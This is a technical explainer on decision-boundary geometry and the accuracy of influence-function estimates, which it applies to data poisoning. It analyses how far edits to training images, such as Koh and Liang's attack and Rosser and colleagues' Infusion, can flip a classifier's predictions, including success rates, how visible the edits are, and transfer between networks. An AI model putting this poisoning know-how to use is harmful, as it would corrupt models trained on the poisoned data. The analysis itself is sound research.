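Both models have their smallest margin in the informative direction. An ideal classifier would ignore the noise and have an infinite margin in the noise directions, but even logistic regression has a finite margin in them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain this with a simple linear classifier whose weights are the sum of $y_i x_i$ over the training points. The informative part of this sum grows in proportion to the number of points $N$, while the noise partly cancels and grows only as $\sqrt{N}$. The remaining noise depends on the particular training points. Shifting $x_i$ by $\delta$ changes the weights by $y_i\delta$,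 so even a shift in a pure noise direction moves the boundary slightly.

### Directions with and without class information

Nobody knows in advance which directions are informative in real photographs. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies correspond to broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies to fine texture. The researchers measured margins in successive groups of frequencies for LeNet on MNIST, DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

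On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones, while on CIFAR-10 they were much more even across frequencies. Measuring margins in random subspaces did not reveal these differences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, since each random subspace contains a similar share of the informative directions.

The pattern could have come from the design of the networks, so the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained again. On MNIST and ImageNet the margins largely swapped too, though not exactly. The networks still learned the task, although accuracy fell from 99.35% to 99.34% for LeNet and from 76.2% to 68.1% for ResNet-50. This is good evidence that the data determine where the small margins are.

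In another experiment, the researchers removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. A DenseNet-121 trained on the filtered images had very large margins at high frequencies, and its accuracy on the original test images was 89.7%, about three points lower than before. A network trained on the original images classified only 27.5% of filtered images correctly, because its boundaries at high frequencies made it sensitive to the removal of those frequencies. When the researchers trained this network for a few more epochs (passes through the training data) on filtered images only, its boundaries at high frequencies disappeared.

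Further training could also restore lost boundaries. A DenseNet-121 trained on both low-frequency and high-frequency versions of CIFAR-10 scored 57.3% on the high-frequency test images. After 30 epochs on the low-frequency version alone, it scored 10.0%, no better than guessing among ten classes. After another 30 epochs on both versions, it scored 59.1%.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude from these experiments that networks create boundaries only in directions where they find information about the class. A direction with a large margin can still contain such information. The standard MNIST networks had large margins at high frequencies, yet a ResNet-18 trained on digits without their low frequencies reached 98.7% accuracy.

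Jetley and colleagues similarly found that the DeepFool attack could produce short perturbations only in subspaces that the network relied on for classification. Discarding those directions to defend a network therefore also reduces its accuracy. For example, shrinking photographs to 100 pixels a side and enlarging them again reduced the accuracy of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, from 57.8% to 48.1%. Perturbations computed for the original network then fooled it 42% of the time, but perturbations ten times as long, still barely visible, fooled it 88% of the time.

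A small margin along a direction shows that the current model uses that direction. But perturbation influence can be largest in a direction the model ignores, as in the sixteen-point logistic example, so a map of margins does not show an attacker which way to shift a training image. The filtering experiments changed every training image in the same way, so they show that the boundary depends on the training set as a whole, but not how much it depends on any one image.

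### Small shifts of the training data

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues next moved the training points by small amounts. In their artificial data, the network could separate the classes using either of two coordinates. The sign of the first gave the label, but its size $\varepsilon$ was small. Along the second, the classes alternated in bands 10 units apart. The other 98 coordinates were noise with a standard deviation of 1.

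For $\varepsilon$ below 0.2, the network used the bands and was almost insensitive to the first coordinate. Above 0.5, it switched abruptly to a flat boundary based on the first coordinate alone. Shifting each point by about 0.3, far less than the noise, was enough to change the kind of boundary. The network classified every test point correctly in both cases, and the result did not depend on the random seed. The researchers suspect that training tends to produce boundaries that let straight paths connect points of the same class, but they do not claim this is the only possible cause.

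Perturbation influence would not predict such a switch, because it follows a single minimum of the training loss and the retrained network reached a completely different solution. However, the experiment moved all 10,000 points together, so it does not show that shifting a single point can cause a jump.

Adversarial training also moves the training points slightly, perturbing each image within a fixed radius to raise the current network's loss. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues applied it to DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, ordinary test accuracy fell from 93.0% to 82.9%, and accuracy under attack was 54.9%. The margins grew in all frequency groups, and grew most at high frequencies.

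Surprisingly, the training perturbations were almost entirely at low frequencies but changed the boundary most in directions orthogonal to them. A similar effect is possible in logistic regression, where the inverse Hessian can turn a shift in one direction into a change of weights in another. However, adversarial training computes new perturbations throughout training, whereas perturbation influence estimates the effect of one small, fixed shift.

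An experiment that altered only 100 images comes closer to measuring how the boundary depends on individual training points. The researchers took a ResNet-18 with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and chose 100 of its 50,000 training images at random. They replaced each one with its DeepFool adversarial example, kept the original label and continued training. Test accuracy stayed at 90%. The boundary around the 100 altered images moved much further away in the original adversarial direction, while the boundary around 1,000 unaltered training images changed far less.

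The unaltered images are a useful comparison because the boundary also moves when the data stay the same. Mickisch and colleagues tracked margins over 40 epochs of ordinary training on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The average margin jumped after the first epoch and then declined, even while the test error was still falling. Training and test images had similar margins throughout. Altering the data may therefore not cause all of the change seen after further training.

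The 100-image result shows that a few training points can hold a network's boundary in place locally. This is expected, because each altered image kept its old label but lay just beyond the boundary, so the network had to move the boundary to fit it. The researchers did not choose their shifts by influence, measure how any single altered image affected a test image, or compare the results with a predicted change.

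Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues compare the altered images to support vectors, but note that the points supporting a network's boundary need not be the closest to it, which makes them harder to identify. The boundary-movement formula from the logistic section could in principle rank training points by estimating how far shifting each one would move a given part of the boundary.

### How many directions lead to the boundary

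In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, researchers searched around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images for the shortest perturbation that changed the class, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on. Each perturbed image had to stay within the valid range of pixel values. They found 50 such directions for every image and then stopped, so 50 is a lower bound on the number that exist among the image's 3,072 dimensions.

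The table shows how many images out of 100 a perturbation of a given length could push across the boundary in the first and tenth directions. The counts follow from the accuracies the researchers report for a standard network and an adversarially trained one.

| Length | Standard, first | Standard, tenth | Adversarially trained, first | Adversarially trained, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
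| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |

A perturbation of length 0.25, spread evenly over an image, changes each colour value by about one 8-bit level. For the standard network, a perturbation that small in the tenth direction was enough for 89 images.

A flat boundary cannot produce this result, because the shortest path to it is perpendicular and every direction at right angles to that path runs parallel to the boundary. A linear classifier with ten classes has at most nine flat boundaries around any image, so the search would find at most nine directions if the pixel limits played no part. Finding 50 means the boundary bends or many separate pieces of it lie close to the image.

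To see what happens between these directions, the researchers sampled 100 random combinations of them in each subspace and measured the distance to the boundary. The distances increased smoothly with the number of dimensions, but less than proportionally. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples occupy small isolated pockets. However, the boundary was sometimes much further away between two directions than along either of them. The distances exclude samples whose boundary point fell outside the valid pixel range. For the standard network, these were more than half the samples in some subspaces.

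The results were similar for a larger network but weaker on MNIST, where the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of images. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, which leaves little room to make dark pixels darker or bright pixels brighter. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did not enforce pixel limits, so some of their larger margins may end at points that are not valid images.

### Curvature and the limits of a linear step

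The curvature of a boundary in a given direction is one over the radius of the circle that fits it best there. Let $m$ be the distance from an image to the nearest boundary point, and let $\kappa$ be the curvature, counted as positive if the boundary bends towards the image. At a sideways distance $t$ from the nearest point, the boundary has moved closer by about $\kappa t^2/2$:

$$\text{height of the boundary} \approx m - \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa t^2.$$

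A linear approximation leaves out the second term. With $m = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.2$, a step at right angles to the shortest path reaches the boundary at a distance of about 1, but it would never reach a flat boundary. With $\kappa = -0.2$, the boundary bends away. A step at 75 degrees to the shortest path then reaches it at a distance of 0.46, compared with a linear estimate of 0.39, and a step at more than about 79 degrees misses it.

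*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* measured curvature at boundary points around 50 images. Every point had positive curvature in some directions and negative curvature in others, and the average tended to be negative in the standard network. The boundary curved more within the adversarial subspaces than within random ones, so linear estimates are least reliable in the directions an attacker would use. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter.

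In the same work, the researchers criticise earlier curvature formulas, which they tested on spheres, where every curvature should be one over the radius. One formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's later work had an average error of about 150 on a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 1. The case against a formula by Poole and colleagues is weaker. That formula had an average error of 0.1 on the same sphere, which is what nine correct curvatures and one extra zero would give. Its errors on the other spheres fit the same explanation.

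Curvature also limits predictions of how a training shift moves the boundary. The boundary-movement formula follows one boundary point along a fixed normal, but after a large enough movement a different point may be closest to the test image. If a training shift pushes the nearest piece of boundary away, the margin grows only until another piece becomes the nearest, which can happen quickly because dozens of directions lead to the boundary at similar distances. For an attacker, flipping the prediction is easier than increasing the margin, because only one piece of the boundary has to reach the image.

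DeepFool handles curvature by linearising the network again after every step, which takes only a few new gradients because the network stays fixed. Koh and Liang do the equivalent for a training shift by retraining after every step, which takes a full training run each time when every layer is trainable.

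## Retraining tests: how accurate the linear estimate is for continuous inputs

If the linear estimate were accurate for a network in which every layer is trainable, an attacker could plan a shift from one gradient instead of retraining after every step. Retraining tests check its accuracy by comparing the predicted change in test loss with the change measured after retraining on altered data. A mismatch can have at least six sources, each requiring a different experiment to isolate.

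| Source of error | Experiment that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Finite shift of the input | Retrain a convex model at several sizes of shift |
| Finite change in a point's weight | Find a convex model's exact new minimum as the extra weight on one point grows |
| Model not at its minimum | Continue training on unaltered data and see how far the test loss moves anyway |
| Negative or near-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian | Train a small network with and without a penalty on the weights, using the exact Hessian both times |
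| Approximate inversion | Compare exact and approximate inverses on a network small enough for both |
| Randomness in retraining | Repeat the training on the same data with new starting parameters or a new order of examples |

### Convex models

In the four-point classifier, moving the training point from 1 to 2 raises the test loss by 0.141. The gradient estimate predicts 0.136 and the replacement estimate 0.146, so each is off by about 4%. Moving the point from 1 to 5 raises the loss by 0.415, but the gradient estimate predicts 0.542 and the replacement estimate 0.711. The replacement estimate is worse for this larger shift because it includes how the training gradient grows with distance but omits how the curvature grows, which limits how far the line moves.

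Shifting the point both ways and averaging the two rates removes much of this error from the retraining test. A shift of 0.1 to the right raises the test loss at a rate of 0.1369 per unit. Averaging this with the rate for a shift of 0.1 to the left gives 0.1354, close to the derivative of 0.1355.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, isolated the effect of a finite weight. They trained a penalised logistic regression on Fashion-MNIST, gave one training image extra weight and computed the new minimum. They ranked the training images by the measured changes and by the changes that the influence formula predicts, and the two rankings agreed less as the extra weight grew. They also found that removing images gave a different ranking from upweighting them, even when they computed both effects exactly. A method can therefore predict one kind of change well and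 another poorly.

In a large training set each point has little weight, so this error is small. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 55,000 images of the ten digits and chose a test image that it misclassified. They removed the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence one at a time, retraining after each removal. The predicted and measured changes matched closely, with either exact inversion or the stochastic recursion. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) also reports close agreement for penalised logistic regressions on cancer and diabetes data.

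### Small networks

Koh and Liang then tried a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST for 500,000 steps. The network had not reached a minimum, since another 500,000 steps lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12, and its Hessian was not positive definite. They therefore added a damping term of 0.01 to the curvature in every direction. They removed each of the 100 most influential training images, continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps, and found a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted and measured changes.

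This is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the results follow a straight line but ignores the line's slope. It would still be 0.86 if every prediction were ten times too large. *Robust Influence-based Training Methods for Noisy Brain MRI* (2024), for example, omits the factor $1/n$ from its formula for perturbation influence. The omission inflates every predicted effect but changes neither the Pearson correlation nor the Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings.

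In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) asked whether Koh and Liang's result extends to other networks. They began with Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, and networks small enough to invert the exact Hessian. For a network with one hidden layer trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the rank correlation between influence estimates and retraining was 0.97. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular, so they added damping of 0.001. The correlation fell to 0.51, and the predicted parameter changes were much further from the actual ones.

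The rank correlation was also lower in larger networks. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered it from 0.82 to 0.56, and it was considerably lower in a network of depth 8 than in shallow ones. The largest curvature of the loss rose with depth, which Basu and colleagues think partly explains the decline. Approximate inversion explains little of the decline, since replacing the exact inverse with the stochastic recursion lowered the correlations only slightly, though by more in deeper networks.

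Basu and colleagues next tested larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each network they chose the test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss. For each test image, they removed each of the 40 most influential training images and retrained from the existing parameters for 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives the Pearson correlations.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
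|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.41 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| VGG14 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

On MNIST the estimates are good for the smallest network and poor for the deep ones. The effect of weight decay is less clear, because on CIFAR-10 the estimates were better without it for three of the four deeper networks. Each figure comes from one test image and only 40 removals, so a correlation of 0.3 has a 95% range of roughly 0 to 0.56. The gap between 0.95 and 0.24 is probably real, but many of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

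The accuracy of the estimates also depends on the training and test images. In the small network, the estimates were much less accurate for low-influence training images than for the most influential ones. Even for the most influential, the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. An attacker usually wants to flip a correct prediction, so the columns for median loss are more relevant to an attack than those for the highest loss.

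### Noise in the measured change

A low correlation can also mean that the measurement is unreliable. Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet and removed each of the 50 most influential training images for two test images. They continued training for two epochs after each removal, and all the correlations were below 0.15.

As a control, they then trained for two more epochs without removing anything. Accuracy barely changed, but the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Changes of this size can easily hide the effect of one image among 1.2 million. A fairer test subtracts the loss of a control model trained for just as long on the unaltered data.

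In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined these experiments and the procedures for validating influence estimates. Retraining in such a procedure can start from the current parameters (warm start) or from the initial ones (cold start). Basu and colleagues found that the two gave similar results in their comparison, whereas Bae and colleagues found large differences.

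### The proximal Bregman response

Bae and colleagues divided the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from scratch and continuing from the current parameters.
- The proximity gap comes from damping, which acts as a penalty on moving away from the current parameters.
- The non-convergence gap arises because a model that has not reached its minimum changes during further training even if the data stay the same.
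- The linearisation error comes from replacing a curved response with a straight line.
- The solver error comes from inverting the curvature matrix only approximately.

They removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, and measured how much each step from cold-start retraining to the influence estimate changed the network's outputs. Across image classification, regression, image reconstruction and language modelling, the first three gaps accounted for most of the mismatch. In most networks, the linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller. In a small language model trained for only ten epochs, the non-convergence gap was the largest part of the mismatch.

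Bae and colleagues concluded that influence estimates for networks approximate something other than ordinary retraining, which they called the proximal Bregman response. Let $f(\theta, x)$ be the network's outputs, $\theta_0$ its current parameters and $\omega$ the extra weight on a training point $z$. The response is

$$\theta(\omega) = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(f(\theta, x_i), f(\theta_0, x_i)\big) + \omega L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2.$$

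The Bregman divergence $D_i$ replaces the ordinary training loss. If $L_i(u)$ is the loss on training point $i$ when the network's output is $u$, then

$$D_i(u, u_0) = L_i(u) - L_i(u_0) - \nabla L_i(u_0)^\top(u - u_0).$$

For the squared error used in the four-point example, this equals $\frac{1}{2}(u - u_0)^2$, whatever the label. The first term therefore penalises changes to the network's current predictions, whether or not they are correct, and the last term penalises changes to its parameters. Setting $\omega = -1/n$ removes $z$ subject to these two penalties. Since $\theta_0$ minimises the objective when $\omega = 0$, further training changes the parameters only if the data change.

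### Gauss-Newton damping

The new objective also explains why the Gauss-Newton matrix can replace the Hessian. The Hessian of the loss on one training point has two parts:

$$\nabla^2_\theta L = J^\top H_u J + \sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial f_k}\,\nabla^2_\theta f_k.$$

$J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and $H_u$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. For the usual losses $H_u$ is positive semidefinite, so negative curvature can come only from the sum on the right. The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ averages $J^\top H_u J$ over the training points and omits that sum.

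Consider a network with the output $\theta_1\theta_2 x$, trained with squared error on a single point with input 1 and label 0. When both parameters are 1, the two matrices are

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Hessian has eigenvalues of 3 and $-1$, while the Gauss-Newton matrix has eigenvalues of 2 and 0. The Gauss-Newton curvature is zero in the direction that raises one parameter and lowers the other by the same amount, because this change leaves the output unchanged to first order. Adding damping of $\lambda = 0.01$ raises the Gauss-Newton eigenvalues to 2.01 and 0.01, which makes the matrix invertible.

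Damping the Hessian directly can require a much larger $\lambda$. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, found a curvature of about $-5$ in a ResNet trained with a penalty of about $10^{-4}$. Making every curvature positive would require a damping term above 5, which would outweigh all the smaller positive curvatures.

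At $\theta_0$ the Bregman divergence has zero slope with respect to the outputs, so the second part of its Hessian vanishes. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the damped Gauss-Newton matrix $G + \lambda I$ therefore gives the exact influence for this modified objective, but only approximates the influence for ordinary training. By the same argument, if the last step moves weight $1/n$ from $z$ to a shifted input $z_\delta$, the derivative of the response at zero shift is exactly $-\frac{1}{n}(G + \lambda I)^{-1}M$.

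Bae and colleagues compared the influence estimates with all three ways of measuring the effect of a removal. The Pearson correlations for MNIST were:

| Network | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | $-0.55$ | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | $-0.19$ | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | $-0.16$ | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | $-0.28$ | 0.98 |
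| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 removals, chance often produces correlations between −0.44 and 0.44, so most of the retraining figures are hard to distinguish from zero. The test was also harsher than Koh and Liang's, because a randomly chosen image usually has less effect than one of the 100 most influential. However, the high correlations in the last column come from the same networks and show that the calculation itself is accurate, although the rank correlation for LeNet was only 0.52.

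Bae and colleagues therefore reject the claim that influence functions are inherently fragile. They argue that many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not need an exact prediction of retraining. They include data poisoning among these uses, but their argument is weaker there. Whoever trains on the poisoned data does so with the ordinary loss, often from scratch, and has no reason to preserve an earlier model's predictions. Even if an influence estimate closely matches the proximal Bregman response, an attacker cannot tell from that match whether the test image will change class after such training.

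### EK-FAC

The Gauss-Newton matrix is as large as the Hessian, so a big network also needs a compact approximation to it. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each layer separately. Let $a$ be a layer's inputs and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs. The gradient for the layer's weights is then $g a^\top$. K-FAC approximates the layer's curvature by the Kronecker product of the average of $aa^\top$ and the average of $gg^\top$, as though the inputs and gradients were independent.

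A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix has a trillion entries. K-FAC's two averages have a million entries each, and inverting them gives the inverse of the whole approximation. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but makes another pass through the data to re-estimate the curvature along each one. Damping then adds $\lambda$ to each of these curvatures.

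*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to large language models. EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction to K-FAC may not always justify the extra pass over the data. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues used compressed gradients and found no clear improvement over K-FAC in their language models.

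### How long a prediction stays valid

Schioppa and colleagues argue that non-convexity alone does not invalidate the influence formula. They prove that if the Hessian is invertible at the current parameters, a nearby point will have the same gradient after a small change to the loss as the current parameters had before it, and that the formula gives the rate at which this point moves. If the current parameters are a minimum, the new point is too, but retraining is not guaranteed to reach it.

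The problem builds up over training steps. With learning rate $\eta$, each step of gradient descent multiplies a small difference between two models by $1 - \eta c$ in a direction with curvature $c$. Positive curvature shrinks the difference if the steps are small enough, while negative curvature enlarges it. With a curvature of $-5$ and a learning rate of 0.01, the difference grows by 5% per step and is about 130 times as large after 100 steps if the curvature stays constant.

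Schioppa and colleagues derived a bound for the general case. If $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change to the loss and $S$ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, the distance between the two models is at most

$$C\varepsilon S\left(1 + e^{2AS}\right),$$

where $A$ limits how quickly the loss and its gradient can change with the parameters and $C$ limits the effect of the change on the gradient. To check whether the growth is really exponential, they gave 16 training examples extra weight and continued training two networks. One was BERT, a language model that they had fine-tuned to classify sentiment, and the other was a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. In both, the distance from a control model grew exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly.

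They also measured how this affects the predictions. In each run, they slightly reduced the weight of one of 32 training examples and compared the losses on 16 test examples with those of a control model at the same step. Both models saw the training batches in the same order, which removed one source of randomness. For BERT, the correlation between predicted and measured changes in loss was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, it started lower and also declined.

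Influence estimates are still useful despite this fading, though it limits how they can be used. Schioppa and colleagues corrected wrong predictions by relabelling the influential examples that had supported the error, then fine-tuning on influential examples for at most 50 steps. This worked much better than relabelling random examples for BERT, but raised the success rate by only about 2% for the ResNet.

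### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

More recently, Wang and colleagues improved the inversion with a recursion that uses EK-FAC for rescaling. It predicted the effect of retraining a convolutional network much better than EK-FAC alone. However, they removed part of the training set at once and averaged over several trained copies, so their result does not show how accurate the method is for one image and one training run.

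Li and colleagues tested whether influence estimates can find wrong labels. They trained ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images after corrupting a fifth of the labels, and used a separate set of 5,000 correctly labelled images to judge which training images were harmful. When they used the stochastic recursion to estimate each training image's influence on the loss on the trusted images, 65% of the top-ranked tenth had wrong labels. This rose to 78% when they replaced the loss with the score margin between the correct class and its closest competitor. Removing the images found with the margin and retraining raised test accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. The estimates are thus useful for choosing groups of images to inspect or remove, but unreliable for predicting the effect of removing a single image.

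Sindlinger and colleagues applied a similarly practical test to language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained models with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact, then checked whether they could identify those sentences using influence estimates. On average, the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the construction or fact. They also note that the result of retraining without a single example is highly sensitive to randomness, so one run could differ from even a perfect estimate of the average effect.

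### From removed points to shifted inputs

Nearly all of these tests remove training points or change their weights. Some of the results carry over to shifted inputs because both predictions use $s_{\text{test}}$, which is multiplied by the training point's gradient for a removal and by $M\delta$ for a shift. Both predictions can fail if retraining takes a network to a different minimum.

An influence estimate can be accurate for removing a training point but inaccurate for shifting it. In the four-point classifier, the correct $s_{\text{test}}$ is $(-0.0704, -0.88)$. Suppose an approximate solver returned $(-0.5704, -0.38)$ instead. For the training point at 1, whose gradient is $(-0.4, -0.4)$, the two errors cancel, so the upweighting influence is still correct at $-0.380$ and a test that removed this point would not detect the error. But the perturbation influence, which depends on $M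 = (0.2, 0.6)$, would be 0.086 instead of 0.136.

The effect of a small shift in a training input is easier to predict than the effect of removing the example, because the derivative is exact at zero shift. It is also harder to measure, because it shrinks with the shift while the noise from retraining does not. A direct test on a network would therefore need a control model with the same starting parameters and batch order, and several shifts in both directions to separate curvature from noise.

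In their dog-or-fish attack, Koh and Liang retrained the classifier after perturbing training images, but they counted flipped predictions and did not compare predicted changes in loss with measured ones. They also recomputed the direction at every step, so the flips are evidence that many short steps can succeed, but they do not establish how large a perturbation a single linear estimate can handle accurately.

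## CIFAR-10: moving predictions by editing training images

Rosser and colleagues tested the perturbation direction on a network in which every layer is trainable. Koh and Liang retrained their classifier after every step, but Rosser and colleagues computed all edits from one trained model and retrained only at the end. Their results therefore show how far an attacker can get without correcting the direction during the attack.

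### One hundred edited images per target

The model was a small residual network, trained for ten epochs on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. Each run paired a test image with a target class, such as a photograph of a car with the class "ship". The aim was to make the retrained network predict the target class.

Rosser and colleagues first used EK-FAC to find the 100 training images with the most negative influence on the target class. By their account, giving these images less weight in training would raise the target's probability. They then edited the pixels of these images, which make up 0.2% of the training set, in 50 small steps. The perturbation formula predicts that these steps will raise the target's log-probability. Finally, they went back to the network after nine epochs of training and trained it for one more epoch with the edited images. The original network had the same amount of training,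 so it is a reasonable comparison.

They did this for each of 200 test images with all ten target classes, making 2,000 runs. The target class's probability rose in every run. The target was the top prediction in 10% of runs before retraining and 37.4% after.

The network predicts exactly one of the ten classes for each test image, so by design the target was already the top prediction in 200 of the 2,000 runs (10%) before retraining. After retraining, it was the top prediction in 747. Assuming the first 200 did not change, the attack succeeded in 547 of the 1,800 runs where a flip was possible, or 30%.

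Koh and Liang flipped the predictions on 57% of their test images by altering one training image for each. Their task was easier because their classifier had two classes and one trainable layer, while Infusion had to move predictions to a particular class out of ten.

Rosser and colleagues compared several methods in 50 runs each to check whether the direction of the edits mattered. Random noise with the same maximum pixel change raised the target's probability by at most about 10 percentage points, so most of the effect came from the direction. Infusion also did much better than replacing the single most influential training image with a copy of the test image labelled as the target. Replacing all 100 images with such copies trains the network directly on the wrong label, and Infusion matched this only in some runs.

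### How visible the edits are

Rosser and colleagues describe the edits as visually imperceptible, but their limit on edit size does not guarantee this. They used a limit of 1.0 and a step size of 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that limit allows any pixel to take any value.

The number of steps is a tighter constraint. If each step changes a pixel by at most 0.001, as a sign step does, then 50 steps change it by at most 0.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about 13 levels on the 0 to 255 scale of an 8-bit image. However, many classifiers standardise pixel values by dividing them by their standard deviation, which for CIFAR-10 is about a quarter of the full range. In those units, 0.05 is only about 3 levels.

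A change of 3 levels would be hard to see, while a change of 13 might show up in smooth areas such as sky. Both are well above Koh and Liang's limit of half a level, so they would survive in an ordinary image file, where rounding would erase Koh and Liang's edits.

### Other networks and longer retraining

An attacker may not know which network someone will train on the edited images. Rosser and colleagues computed edits using either the residual network or a simple convolutional network, then tested them on both. They covered all 100 pairs of true and target class, with three test images for each pair.

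The edits transferred in both directions between the two networks, but weakly and unevenly. Edits computed on the convolutional network generally worked better on the residual network than the reverse. The target's probability often rose by 20 to 50 points, in some cases close to the effect on the original network. These figures are the best result for each pair of classes, so they overstate what an attacker could typically expect.

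The effect also weakened with longer retraining, whereas in a convex model it would usually strengthen. One epoch is about 2,800 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. By Wang and colleagues' rule for recursions that stop early, this corresponds to adding about 0.036 to every curvature. Infusion's calculation added only $10^{-8}$, so it predicts parameters that have moved much further along flat directions than one epoch allows. Longer retraining would bring a convex model's parameters closer to the predicted ones.

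A likelier explanation is that influence predictions fade in non-convex networks, as Schioppa and colleagues measured. Infusion was weaker still on language models, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) says it changes behaviour reliably only in vision.

### Differentiating through training

Perturbation influence assumes that training ends at a minimum and that retraining finds the nearby minimum for the altered data. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) avoids both assumptions by differentiating through the training run. Training is a long sequence of calculations, so the chain rule can trace how changing one training pixel affects the final model. The paper calls the resulting gradient a metagradient.

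In the simplest case, each training step uses the whole training set and a learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla R(\theta_t).$$

Shifting a training input changes the gradient at every step, and each change carries over to all later steps. To add up these effects, start from the test loss after the last step, $T$, and work backwards:

$$v_T = \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_T), \qquad v_t = (I - \eta H_t)\,v_{t+1}.$$

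Here $H_t$ is the Hessian at step $t$. The vector $v_t$ gives the rate at which the final test loss responds to a small change in the parameters at that step. With $M_t = \nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z, \theta_t)$, the metagradient is

$$\frac{dL_{\text{test}}}{dx} = -\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} M_t^\top v_{t+1}.$$

This requires Hessian-vector products but no inverse Hessian. If the model is already at a minimum with positive curvature, $H_t$ and $M_t$ stay constant, and the sum is the geometric series for $H^{-1}$. For a small enough learning rate, the sum then approaches perturbation influence as the number of steps grows.

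For example, suppose gradient descent estimates the mean of ten numbers, starting from 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. After ten steps, the estimate has covered 65% of the distance to the mean. Raising one of the numbers by 1 raises the mean by 0.1, and perturbation influence predicts the same change in the estimate. But the estimate after ten steps rises by only 0.065, and the metagradient gives exactly this change.

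The difficulty is memory. The backward calculation needs the parameters from every training step, in reverse order. Storing the intermediate results of every operation would take terabytes even for a small MNIST model.

Engstrom and colleagues solve this with REPLAY, an algorithm that saves the state of training at a few points and reruns the steps in between as needed. For $T$ training steps and a chosen number $k$, it stores on the order of $k\log_k T$ states and runs the training $1 + \log_k T$ times. With 1,024 steps and $k = 32$, it stores about 64 states and runs the training three times. The reruns have to reproduce the original run exactly, so the order of the images and all other sources of randomness stay fixed.

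### Smooth training

Even an exact derivative may be useless for choosing an edit if it changes abruptly as the data change. Engstrom and colleagues found that metagradients of standard training routines were often infinite and generally unhelpful, so they looked for training routines whose results respond more smoothly to changes in the data.

To measure smoothness, they train three models: one on the original data, one on data shifted by a small amount in a random direction, and one on data shifted twice as far. Let $a_j$ be the change in parameter $j$ from the first model to the second, and $b_j$ the change from the second to the third. The score is

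$$\hat S = \sum_j \frac{d_j}{\sum_k d_k}\,\operatorname{sign}(a_j)\,\operatorname{sign}(b_j), \qquad d_j = |a_j + b_j|.$$

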